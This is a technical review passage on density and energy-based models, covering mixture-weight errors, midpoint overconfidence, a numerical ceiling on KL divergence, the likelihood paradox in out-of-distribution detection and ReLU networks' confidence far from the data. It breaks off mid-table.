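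Zhang and colleagues propose filling the gap instead. They mix the data with samples from a broad Gaussian, fit an energy model to the mixture, and subtract the Gaussian's known density. On a mixture of four two-dimensional Gaussians with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this lowered the KL divergence from 3.52 to 0.17. However, the method is unlikely to give reliable energies in the gap, because almost all the fitted density there comes from the added Gaussian. The subtraction therefore leaves a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, and a fitting error of 1% could be many times larger than the true density or make the result negative.

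Wrong weights and a low-energy ridge are related errors, but a model can have one without the other. The energy difference between two modes is the slope added up along the whole path between them, while the height of the midpoint is the slope added up along half of it. If the slope is too shallow by the same amount on both sides of the midpoint, the errors cancel over the whole path, so the modes have the right weights even though the midpoint's energy is far too low. A training method that recovers the weights therefore doesn't necessarily remove the ridge.

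### Why diffusion samples can have the right weights

Diffusion models often generate modes in the right proportions despite the score's insensitivity to mixture weights. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why. At intermediate noise levels the modes overlap, so mixtures with different weights have different scores in regions with many noisy samples. Generation passes through these levels first, and the samples are already divided between the modes by the time the modes separate.

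For two Gaussians of equal spread, Dennehy and colleagues prove that a small error in the scores, averaged over noise levels, implies a small error in the mixture weights. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of dimensions grows. They also trained diffusion models on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of which were ones. The share of ones among the generated images was within 1% of the correct value. When they changed the noise schedule so that the model spent less time at the informative noise levels, the error rose to 31%, but the images looked about as good as before, so image quality is a poor check on the weights.

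OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, treat blindness as an unsolved problem and study the learned energy rather than the samples. Their network outputs an energy at each noise level, and an added loss trains it to classify noisy examples by noise level. If the model gives a mode too little weight at low noise, it will misclassify many examples from that mode, so the loss links the heights of the energies at different levels.

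They tested the loss on a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 128 dimensions. With score matching alone, the classification loss was 383.53, compared with 4.40 when they also trained on it. The Fisher divergence was about the same, at 6.78 and 6.91, and a measure of sample error was lower with score matching alone, at 1.99 against 3.54. Score matching had thus produced good scores and good samples, but energies that were inconsistent across noise levels. Comparing the two models on classification loss favours the one trained to reduce it. But OuYang and colleagues also added the loss to an existing method for estimating a molecule's solvation free energy, which moved the estimate from 27.30 to 29.02, closer to the reference value of 29.43.

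The two findings don't conflict, because a sampler uses the scores at every noise level, whereas a user who needs a density usually reads the energy at only one. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) derives both effects in a single model, in which each response follows one of two opposite linear trends. With suitable weighting, the score matching loss summed over noise levels equals the KL divergence for the clean data minus that at the highest noise level, so minimising it is almost equivalent to maximum likelihood, which does recover the weights. But at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights vanishes as the trends move apart.

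Their result relies on using the same parameters at every noise level, so what the model learns at high noise also fixes the weights at low noise. An ordinary network that takes the noise level as an input doesn't have to keep the weights consistent across noise levels. Low noise levels are also the least informative about the weights. According to *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2026), the score's information about where the data lie is stronger than its information about how probability is distributed there, by a factor that grows as 1/σ² as the noise level σ approaches zero.

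*Energy Discrepancies* (Schröder, Ou and colleagues, 2023) describes an older alternative that compares the energy of each data point with a smoothed energy at a noisy copy of it. The method is equivalent to score matching over a range of noise levels, and it approaches maximum likelihood as the range grows. On 25 equally weighted Gaussians in the plane, it estimated the log density more accurately than ordinary score matching, which failed to learn the equal weights.

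None of these methods strongly penalizes a wrong density at the midpoint. Suppose the density there is 0.1 at a high noise level, and a ridge leaves it at 2 × 10⁻⁶ at a low noise level where it should be practically zero. The ridge would raise the classification loss of OuYang and colleagues by only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a noisy example at that point. Maximum likelihood is no stricter, since it averages over data that almost never include the midpoint. These losses can make the densities in the gap very small, but a correct posterior also requires the ratio between them to be right.

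### Three classes in five dimensions

Park and Matsumoto measured the posterior in such a gap. Their energy model is meant for hybrid Bayesian networks, which link discrete variables, such as a diagnosis, to continuous ones, such as test results. A single small neural network takes the measurements, a learned vector representing the class and an encoding of the noise level, and outputs one energy. To classify an input, they evaluate the network once per class at the lowest noise level and apply Bayes' rule.

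Training combines score matching over many noise levels, a penalty that keeps the class vectors apart, and a cross-entropy loss, which Park and Matsumoto call an anchor. Cross-entropy is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It sets the relative energy levels of the classes only at training examples, none of which are near the midpoint.

The training set had 30,000 examples from the five-dimensional version of the three-class problem, in which the exact posterior at the midpoint is one third for each class. All the cluster centres are about 11 standard deviations from the midpoint. The exact energy rises by about 62 units from a mode to the midpoint in every class. The Gaussian formula gives 5 × 2²/(2 × 0.4²) = 62.5 for a class with one mode, and 61.8 for the bimodal class because both modes contribute to the density at the midpoint.

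In the trained network, the energy of the bimodal class rose by only 13 units, about 49 too few. An error of that size would be enough to multiply the odds in favour of that class by about 10²¹, and the network gave it a probability of practically 1. On 200 inputs drawn from the data distribution, the network's average KL divergence from the exact posterior was only around 10⁻⁷, so the model would have looked nearly perfect in an ordinary test.

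The ridge probably doesn't account for the whole error. Park and Matsumoto report energy gaps of 80 to 128 units between the bimodal class and the others. If these gaps apply at the midpoint and the modes of all the classes have similar energies, the other two classes are roughly 93 to 141 units above their modes there, when they should be only 62 above. Correcting the ridge alone would therefore leave the bimodal class at least 31 units below the others, and the network would still choose it with near certainty.

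Park and Matsumoto attribute the ridge to the smoothness of the network and the absence of any training signal between the modes. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the overly smooth scores that Aithal and colleagues found in diffusion models. But Park and Matsumoto have not removed the parts of their loss one at a time, so the effect of the cross-entropy term is unknown. That term falls when the network makes the other classes' energies higher than the bimodal class's wherever there are examples of the bimodal class, and a smooth network could keep them higher in the gap too.

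They compared the energy model with two others that learn a density for each class. One is a mixture density network, which outputs the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians, here three per class. The other is a conditional normalising flow with three layers. The table gives the KL divergence at the midpoint for four training runs that differed only in random seed. None of the three models uses the regulariser that Park and Matsumoto propose.

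| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 45 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy model | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.32 |
| Mixture density network | 9.6547 | 1.0182 | 8.6228 | 8.8174 | 7.03 |
| Conditional flow | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.32 |

The mixture density network made the opposite error and gave the bimodal class too little probability, about zero in three runs and 16% in the fourth. It divided the rest unevenly between the two classes with one mode. Averaging the four posteriors would still give the bimodal class only 4%. A low-energy ridge doesn't explain this error, since a ridge would make the bimodal class too probable.

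It fails even though a mixture of Gaussians can represent these classes exactly. Small errors near the data can become large ones at the midpoint, 11 standard deviations away, even without any smoothness problem. Each class has about 10,000 examples, and even an ideal fit of one Gaussian to that many examples would typically get the energy at the midpoint wrong by about 0.4. If training leaves the estimated variance 10% too small, the energy there is nearly 7 units too high, which cuts the odds of the class by a factor of about 800.

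Park and Matsumoto consider queries at such a point routine in Bayesian networks, though practically no draw from the training distribution would land there. In this layout the midpoint is also the average of all the data, so a program that replaced missing measurements with their averages would produce it.

### A ceiling at 17.3221

The repeated value of 17.3221 is probably a numerical ceiling. If the software replaces zero probabilities with a floor of 10⁻¹², the largest possible divergence for three equally likely classes is

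(2/3) ln(10¹²) − ln 3 = 17.3221,

which matches the reported value to every digit. Two other results point to the same floor. For the fourth run of the mixture density network, Park and Matsumoto give posterior probabilities of 0.86, 0 and 0.14. Replacing the zero with 10⁻¹² gives a divergence of 8.8174, as in the table. They also tested five classes, for which the ceiling would be (4/5) ln(10¹²) − ln 5 = 20.50, and 20.50 is the largest value they report there.

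The zero variance therefore shows only that two classes had probabilities at or below 10⁻¹² in each run, not that all four runs learned the same energies. This is strong evidence of extreme overconfidence, but any differences below that threshold are lost. The divergence also doesn't show which class had the highest probability. Park and Matsumoto report separately that for the energy model it was always the bimodal class. The flow's divergence would be the same even if its most probable class had differed between runs.

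The improvement from the regulariser is real, but its reported size also depends partly on the floor, which is a programming choice. With the regulariser, the energy model's divergence averaged 0.058 over the same four seeds, which Park and Matsumoto describe as 300 times better. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ the ratio would have been about 140, and with a floor of 10⁻²⁴ about 620. The floor understates the unregularised model's error. If the energy gaps at the midpoint were 80 and 128, that model's divergence without a floor would be (80 + 128)/3 − ln 3, or about 68.

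The number of seeds also matters. Park and Matsumoto also report a 770-fold improvement for the same setting, based on only the first two seeds, for which the regularised model happened to do better.

Easier versions of the test show variation that is otherwise hidden by a ceiling effect. The next table lists Park and Matsumoto's three-class results for the unregularised energy model, ordered by the exact rise in energy from a single mode to the midpoint, calculated from the Gaussian formula. The main experiment uses a distance scale of 2.0.

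| Dimensions | Distance scale | Exact energy rise | KL divergence for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.44, 0.83, 2.90 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 0.66, 7.01 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 15.6 | 12.95, 5.80 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 2.75, 13.89 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 31.3 | 16.05, 17.32 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 35.2 | 16.82, 17.32 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 62.5 | 17.32, 17.32 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 70.3 | 17.32, 17.32 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 125.0 | 17.32, 17.32 |

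The fourth row has the same dimensions, distance scale and spread as the four-cluster example. One run had a divergence of 2.75 and the other 13.89. If each network favoured one class and split the remaining probability evenly between the other two, each of those two would have had a probability of about 0.003 in the first run and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the second. Park and Matsumoto call the failure structural rather than an accident of initialisation. The table supports this in that the error appears in every run, but the size of the error in two dimensions depends heavily on the seed.

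The error generally grows with the exact rise in energy, as expected if a ridge stays at roughly the same height while the true energies climb. Park and Matsumoto model the ridge this way and predict that the gap between classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and the square of the distance scale. For the main experiment, however, their formula gives a gap of about 49 units, well below the 80 to 128 they measured.

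Adding bimodal classes usually reduced the midpoint error. In five dimensions with a distance scale of 2.0, the divergences fell from 17.27 and 12.98 with five classes (three bimodal) to 13.78 and 4.32 with seven classes (five bimodal). Park and Matsumoto attribute this to more bimodal classes sharing the probability. Several ridges cross at the same point, so their errors partly cancel in Bayes' rule, although the two unimodal classes still get too little probability.

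### How errors add across observations

A Bayesian network often combines several observations of the same unknown. If the observations are independent given the class, their densities multiply, so their energies add. This rule is correct, but it also adds the errors in the energies. Suppose a model gives one class 90% and two others 5% each at a point where the exact posterior is uniform. The model's odds for the first class against each of the others are 18 to 1. With three such observations, the exact odds stay at 1 to 1, but the model's odds become 18³, or 5,832 to 1, and its confidence in the first class rises to 99.97%.

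Park and Matsumoto tested this with three two-dimensional observations, each with one bimodal class and two others in the same arrangement. They placed every available observation at its midpoint and tried all seven combinations, which were each observation alone, each pair and all three. They trained the energy model and the mixture density network on single observations and combined the observations by Bayes' rule. For comparison, they trained a separate ordinary classifier for each combination. The table gives KL divergences averaged over four seeds.

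| Observations available | Energy model | Mixture density network | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.3 | 2.50 | 1.39, 1.10, 0.74 |
| Two | 13.2 | 5.93 | 1.13, 1.35, 0.61 |
| All three | 14.6 | 9.39 | 0.70 |

If one observation gives a divergence of D, then m identical ones give at most m(D + ln 3) − ln 3. For the mixture density network, D is 2.50, so the limit is 6.10 for two observations and 9.70 for three, and the measured values are slightly below these limits. For the energy model, the limits are 21.7 and 33.1, which exceed the ceiling of 17.32. Its error seems to grow more slowly in the table at least partly because the floor cuts it off. With all three observations, two of the energy model's four runs reached the ceiling, while another had a divergence of only 7.676.

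The separate classifiers showed no such accumulation, because each learned directly from the combined observations. They were still overconfident, with divergences between 0.61 and 1.39, which correspond to a confidence of about 83% to 95% if the other two classes split the remainder equally. On 100 inputs drawn from the data distribution, with all three observations available, every method was almost exactly right.

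The regularised energy model had the lowest error for every combination, but its divergence also rose, from 0.014 with one observation to 0.059 with two and 0.132 with all three. Reducing the error of each observation delays the accumulation but does not prevent it. An application with dozens of observations would need a much smaller error for each one.

Dependence between observations causes a separate problem. Park and Matsumoto also tested a case in which a hidden variable shifted two observations in the same way. Methods that treated the observations as independent had divergences of about 0.5 to 0.7 on the most affected inputs, even when they modelled each observation well, because their rule for combining the observations was wrong. A network that received both observations together reduced the divergence to 0.034.

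### Medical data and replication

The difference between the models almost disappeared on real data. Park and Matsumoto divided the 30 features of a public breast cancer dataset into three groups of ten, treated each group as one observation and again tested all seven combinations. They scored each model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. The four methods' average scores over the combinations differed by less than 0.10. None of these models used the regulariser, so this comparison doesn't show how it would perform on real data.

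Park and Matsumoto explain that each diagnosis forms roughly a single cluster in this dataset, so there is no gap between modes of the same class for a ridge to cross. The test would probably have missed a ridge anyway, because it used held-out patients, who resemble those in the training data. On the artificial data, the large differences appeared only at the midpoint, and the unregularised models were already nearly perfect on ordinary inputs. The breast cancer result therefore shows that the problem has little effect on typical patients in one dataset. It doesn't show what posterior the models would give an unusual patient, for whom nobody knows the exact posterior.

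As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the midpoint experiment. Work on smooth generators and diffusion models independently supports the general mechanism, but the energies, the behaviour across seeds and the comparison between models all come from a single paper with two to four runs per setting. A replication would be easy to run, since the networks are small and the data artificial. It could avoid the ceiling by reporting the energy differences between classes at the midpoint, which should all be zero in this layout.

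## Density models that rate unfamiliar data as likely

One way to guard against unwarranted confidence is to train a separate density model on the classifier's inputs and ignore the classifier wherever that model assigns a low density. Such a check could have caught the midpoint error in Park and Matsumoto's experiment. The midpoint lay on a ridge 13 energy units above the modes, while only about one draw in a thousand from a five-dimensional Gaussian lies more than 10 units above its mode. A threshold set to reject those rare draws would also have rejected the midpoint.

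The same check can fail badly with images, because density models often assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to new images from their own training distribution. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox, where "likelihood" means the density a model assigns to an input.

### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared its densities for new CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN's photographs of house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

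| Training set | New images from the same set | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴. The house numbers as a group had higher densities, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A VAE and a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same effect. Averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it, and stopping the training early would not remove it either. The effect went only one way, since a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower density.

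Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained another flow, RealNVP, on CIFAR-10 and used low density to detect house numbers. The area under the ROC curve was 0.06, far worse than chance. Raising a density threshold would have rejected CIFAR-10 images long before house numbers. Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, can also fail catastrophically as a detector.

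### Contrast and complexity

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to contrast. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, so its images lie nearer the centre of the data. To see the effect of this, the researchers approximated the log density by a quadratic around the centre, for a version of Glow that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. On average, the log density of SVHN then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by

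(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²)/(2σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the flow's noise, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on the network's weights. The other three numbers are the differences between the two collections' variances in each colour channel. Because squares can't be negative, no choice of weights gives SVHN a lower density than CIFAR-10 under this approximation. The formula doesn't depend on which collection the flow learned from, which explains why the effect is one-way. As a further test, Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards grey, and the densities of both collections rose.

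The approximation is crude far from the centre, and the result doesn't extend to flows that stretch volume unevenly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the density of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it clearly separated the two. Low contrast therefore makes the error likely in an ordinary flow, but not inevitable.

Density also depends strongly on image complexity in a more recent model. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained an energy model on greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, with an added loss that keeps energies consistent across noise levels. The log densities of 50,000 test photographs spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, a ratio of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ between the highest and lowest densities. The photographs with the highest density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and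 those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Higher contrast lowered the density, while brightness had little effect.

Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave almost the same densities, so the ranking does not depend on the particular training set, although both networks could share a bias. A density threshold based on this model would reject detailed photographs first, even though they come from the training distribution.

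### Shortcuts in flows

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for a cause in how flows process images. Flows such as Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers, each of which splits the pixels into two groups. A small network takes one group as input and predicts a shift and a scale for the other. A larger scale raises the log density only if the shift nearly cancels the pixel values. The flow therefore assigns a high density to any image in which the network can predict some pixels accurately from the rest.

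Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values in most images, so a network trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit. Large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict, which is why simple images receive high density. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the layers predict one half of an image from the other, the flow also learned a shortcut in which early layers copied information about one half into the other and later layers used it to reconstruct even unfamiliar images.

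Making these shortcuts harder to use improved the ranking. When the researchers forced the small networks to pass information through a narrow layer, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher density than digits. A flow trained on celebrity faces also improved, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

These results are good evidence that the paradox comes partly from the model. The true density of a collection of images doesn't depend on the choice of network, so if two networks rank clothing and digits in opposite orders, at least one must be wrong. Among other kinds of model, a PixelCNN also predicts pixels from their neighbours and could use a similar shortcut, but it's less clear how the explanation would apply to a VAE.

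### Density and probability mass

A perfect density model can also rate unfamiliar data as likely, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the mean, so the mean is the densest point. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so the shell's probability is proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √(d−1), or about √d when d is large.

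Samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions typically lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the mean, and more than 99.9% lie between 53 and 58 from it. The density at the mean is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample, yet fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within a distance of 50 from the mean.

Suppose the unfamiliar data come from a second Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Its samples lie about 28 from the mean, where the first Gaussian's log density is about 1,152 higher than at the first Gaussian's own samples. A perfect model of the first Gaussian would therefore rate practically every unfamiliar sample above every familiar one. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), the effect can arise even if the unfamiliar data are closer to the peak only in directions of low variance, which dominate the density.

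Caterini (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, splits the average log density into two terms. If a model has density p and the test data have density q, the average is

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q),

where the entropy H(q) measures how widely the test data spread. A greater mismatch between the test data and the model lowers the average, but so does greater variety in the test data. In the Gaussian example, the second distribution loses 977 through the mismatch but gains 2,129 through its lower entropy, which gives the net advantage of 1,152.

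In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) likewise trace the paradox to a mismatch between a model's densest region and its typical set, where its samples almost always fall. A basic typicality test rejects an input if its log density is too far above or below the average for familiar data. In the Gaussian example, this test would reject both the mean and samples from the narrower distribution.

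Photographs fit this account less well. Guth and colleagues measured log densities of photographs that spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, whereas those of 50,000 samples from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian would span only about 0.4. A typicality test that accepts most ordinary photographs must therefore accept a very wide range of densities, so it may also accept unfamiliar images.

### Is the model simply wrong?

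Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typicality explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even with infinitely many draws. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and any positive density the model gives them is an error.

They show that this error can be too small to notice in ordinary evaluations. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. If a model moves 1% of its probability evenly to the unfamiliar images, each becomes more probable than any familiar image, yet the average negative log likelihood of familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With just 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average rises to 13.8156. Something similar could happen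 with images of house numbers, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

A model that is too simple for the data can make the same kind of error with only two modes, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates. A single Gaussian fitted to class B of the four-cluster example is densest at the origin, where its density is 0.14 and the true density is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

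Zhang and colleagues also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of many tosses is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75% heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. Small size and high probability alone therefore don't justify using the typical set to define what is familiar.

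They also object that if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, a wrong density model may detect unfamiliar data better than a perfect one. To show this, they treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on its samples. The second model fitted the samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but was better at detecting celebrity faces, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 compared with 0.96.

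This surprising consequence doesn't refute the typicality explanation. In an example from Li and colleagues, the familiar and unfamiliar data are one-dimensional Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring by the exact density of the familiar data gives an area under the ROC curve of about 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left gives about 0.92, because it rejects only values on the right, where the unfamiliar data lie. How well a model detects unfamiliar data is therefore only weak evidence of how accurate its density is.

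Estimation error and flow shortcuts are compatible explanations. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values at every training image and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other images. Both densities have the same training loss, so the architecture and training procedure influence where the errors occur.

### A perfect density in other coordinates

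Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the exact density doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous. Whether an object is unusual shouldn't depend on the coordinates used to describe it, but its density does. A change of coordinates that stretches the volume around a point lowers the density there, as in a normalising flow.

A point's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it. In the usual coordinates, the high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its mean. If we instead describe each point by its distance from the mean and its direction, the density of the distance is zero at the mean and highest near √d. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any chosen densities. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a familiar point and an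 anomalous one while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also rely on the density.

In another example, most pixels in an image are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels span such a small range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones. A density test therefore doesn't flag them as unusual, although they would stand out to a person.

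Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density has zero density in all coordinates, so no change of coordinates can rank it above familiar data. This argument works if unfamiliar inputs have zero density and the model assigns them zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that deep density models spread some probability over the whole input space even without it. In practice, a detector has to compare small positive densities, whose order can depend on the coordinates.

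Class probabilities from Bayes' rule don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies every class's density at a point by the same factor, which cancels. The change does affect the density itself, which makes it less reliable as a check on the classifier.

### Repairs

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates in the same way. Likelihood-ratio tests compare the density of an input under a model of the familiar data with its density under a background model. Researchers have used an image compressor as the background model, or trained one on perturbed images or a broad collection of images. Meinke and Hein's formula for combining familiar and unfamiliar inputs also depends only on such a ratio.

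Every background model assumes something about what unfamiliar data will look like. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained on perturbed images fail on some datasets, and proposed a ratio based on a single model instead. But no method can avoid assumptions altogether. Zhang and colleagues proved that any test based on a single number does no better than random guessing on some unfamiliar distribution, even if it uses the exact density.

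*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds a check on local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around an input. If that number is small, the model may place little probability near the input even though the density there is high. The test therefore accepts an input only if both its density and its local dimension are high enough, and it clearly outperformed density alone. Guth and colleagues also found that, among ordinary ImageNet photographs, local dimension is lower around images with higher density, so the check may also reject simple familiar images.

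Three methods from 2026 use other information:

- Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test the noise vector that a continuous flow assigns to an input. For a familiar image, its entries should resemble independent Gaussian draws. A vector of 3,072 ones has exactly the typical length √d, so its density under the noise distribution looks normal, but its entries clearly aren't random. The method needs no unfamiliar data, and the researchers report that it doesn't favour simple images.
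- Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar examples. This corrects the order of the densities even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. In that case, the information must come from the comparison with stored examples, because the flow never receives the image.
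- *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares densities from many parts of a model instead of only the final one, and tests whole batches of inputs. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out about earlier batch methods, inputs in practice rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar.

### Density in feature space

Density models can also be trained on a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The table compares the areas under the ROC curve for these features with those for pixels.

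| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces | SVHN | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. They represent image content better, but they also contain information learned from ImageNet, which the pixel model lacked. On two tabular physics datasets, where each input variable is already meaningful, the areas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 without such features. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) likewise treats the paradox as rare in tabular data.

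Feature density can also help identify a classifier's mistakes. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found that errors tend to occur where the features have low density, including errors on ordinary test images.

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, build this idea into the classifier. An encoder converts the input into a short feature vector. One part of the network turns this vector into ordinary class probabilities χ, while a normalising flow estimates the vector's density. The evidence n is that density multiplied by a constant. The final class probabilities are

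(n₀χ₀ + nχ)/(n₀ + n),

where χ₀ contains the prior probabilities and n₀ is their weight. With three equally likely classes, n₀ = 3 and an ordinary class probability of 98%, the network reports 97% if the evidence is 300, 66% if it is 3, and 34% if it is 0.03. Because the density integrates to one, raising the evidence near the training data lowers it elsewhere.

This method is less sensitive to a low-energy ridge than Bayes' rule is. If the evidence at a mode is 10,000 and a ridge in feature space lies 13 energy units higher, the evidence on the ridge is about 0.02, so the prior dominates. However, the evidence depends on the absolute density, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies. They state explicitly that learned features don't remove the problem.

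Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence eventually falls to zero as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof assumes an encoder built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, along with mild conditions on the encoder's weights and the density. It does not guarantee low evidence at any particular finite distance or in the gaps between modes.

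The main danger of fitting a density model to an encoder's features is feature collapse, in which the encoder gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* notes that training on examples of unfamiliar data can reduce it.

The four-cluster example shows how collapse can arise without hurting accuracy. Suppose the encoder keeps only the sum x₁ + x₂, which is about 4 for class A, 0 for both modes of class B and −4 for class C. The sum alone is enough to classify more than 99.9% of examples correctly, so ordinary training does little to make the encoder keep anything else. But the sum is also 0 at the origin, midway between B's modes, so the origin receives as much evidence for B as the centres of those modes do.

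## Why classifiers grow certain far from the training data

An ordinary classifier has no density estimate to lower its confidence far from the data, so its confidence there depends only on how its logits extrapolate. In a ReLU network, the logits eventually change linearly with distance, and Hein and colleagues proved that this makes confidence approach 1 in almost every direction.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

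A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, so as long as no unit crosses zero, the whole network is affine. Its logits are then a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. The points where units cross zero divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own matrix. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and max or average pooling.

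Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray must end in a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is row k of the region's matrix, a_k is a constant and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The difference between the logits of classes j and k is

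α⟨v_j − v_k, x⟩ + a_j − a_k,

which grows linearly with α unless the inner product is zero. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ therefore pulls ahead of all the others, and the softmax turns its growing lead into a confidence that tends to 1. The same argument works for a ray that starts at any other point.

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Its conclusion then fails only in directions where two classes tie exactly, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them. If two leading classes had identical rows, the difference between their logits would stay constant and confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues doubt that a normally trained network would have identical rows in every outer region, and they leave open how training could enforce them.

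A network with one input and two ReLU units shows both cases. Let the logit of class 1 be max(0, x) − 0.9 max(0, x − 2), and let the logit of class 2 always be 0. For negative x, both units are off and both logits are 0, so the rows are identical and confidence stays at 50% at any distance. For x above 2, the logit difference rises by only 0.1 per unit of distance, but confidence still approaches 100% as x grows. The table gives the confidence in class 1 at three temperatures. The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax, and people use it to make a classifier less confident.

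| x | Logit difference | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 55% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 94% | 57% | 50.3% |
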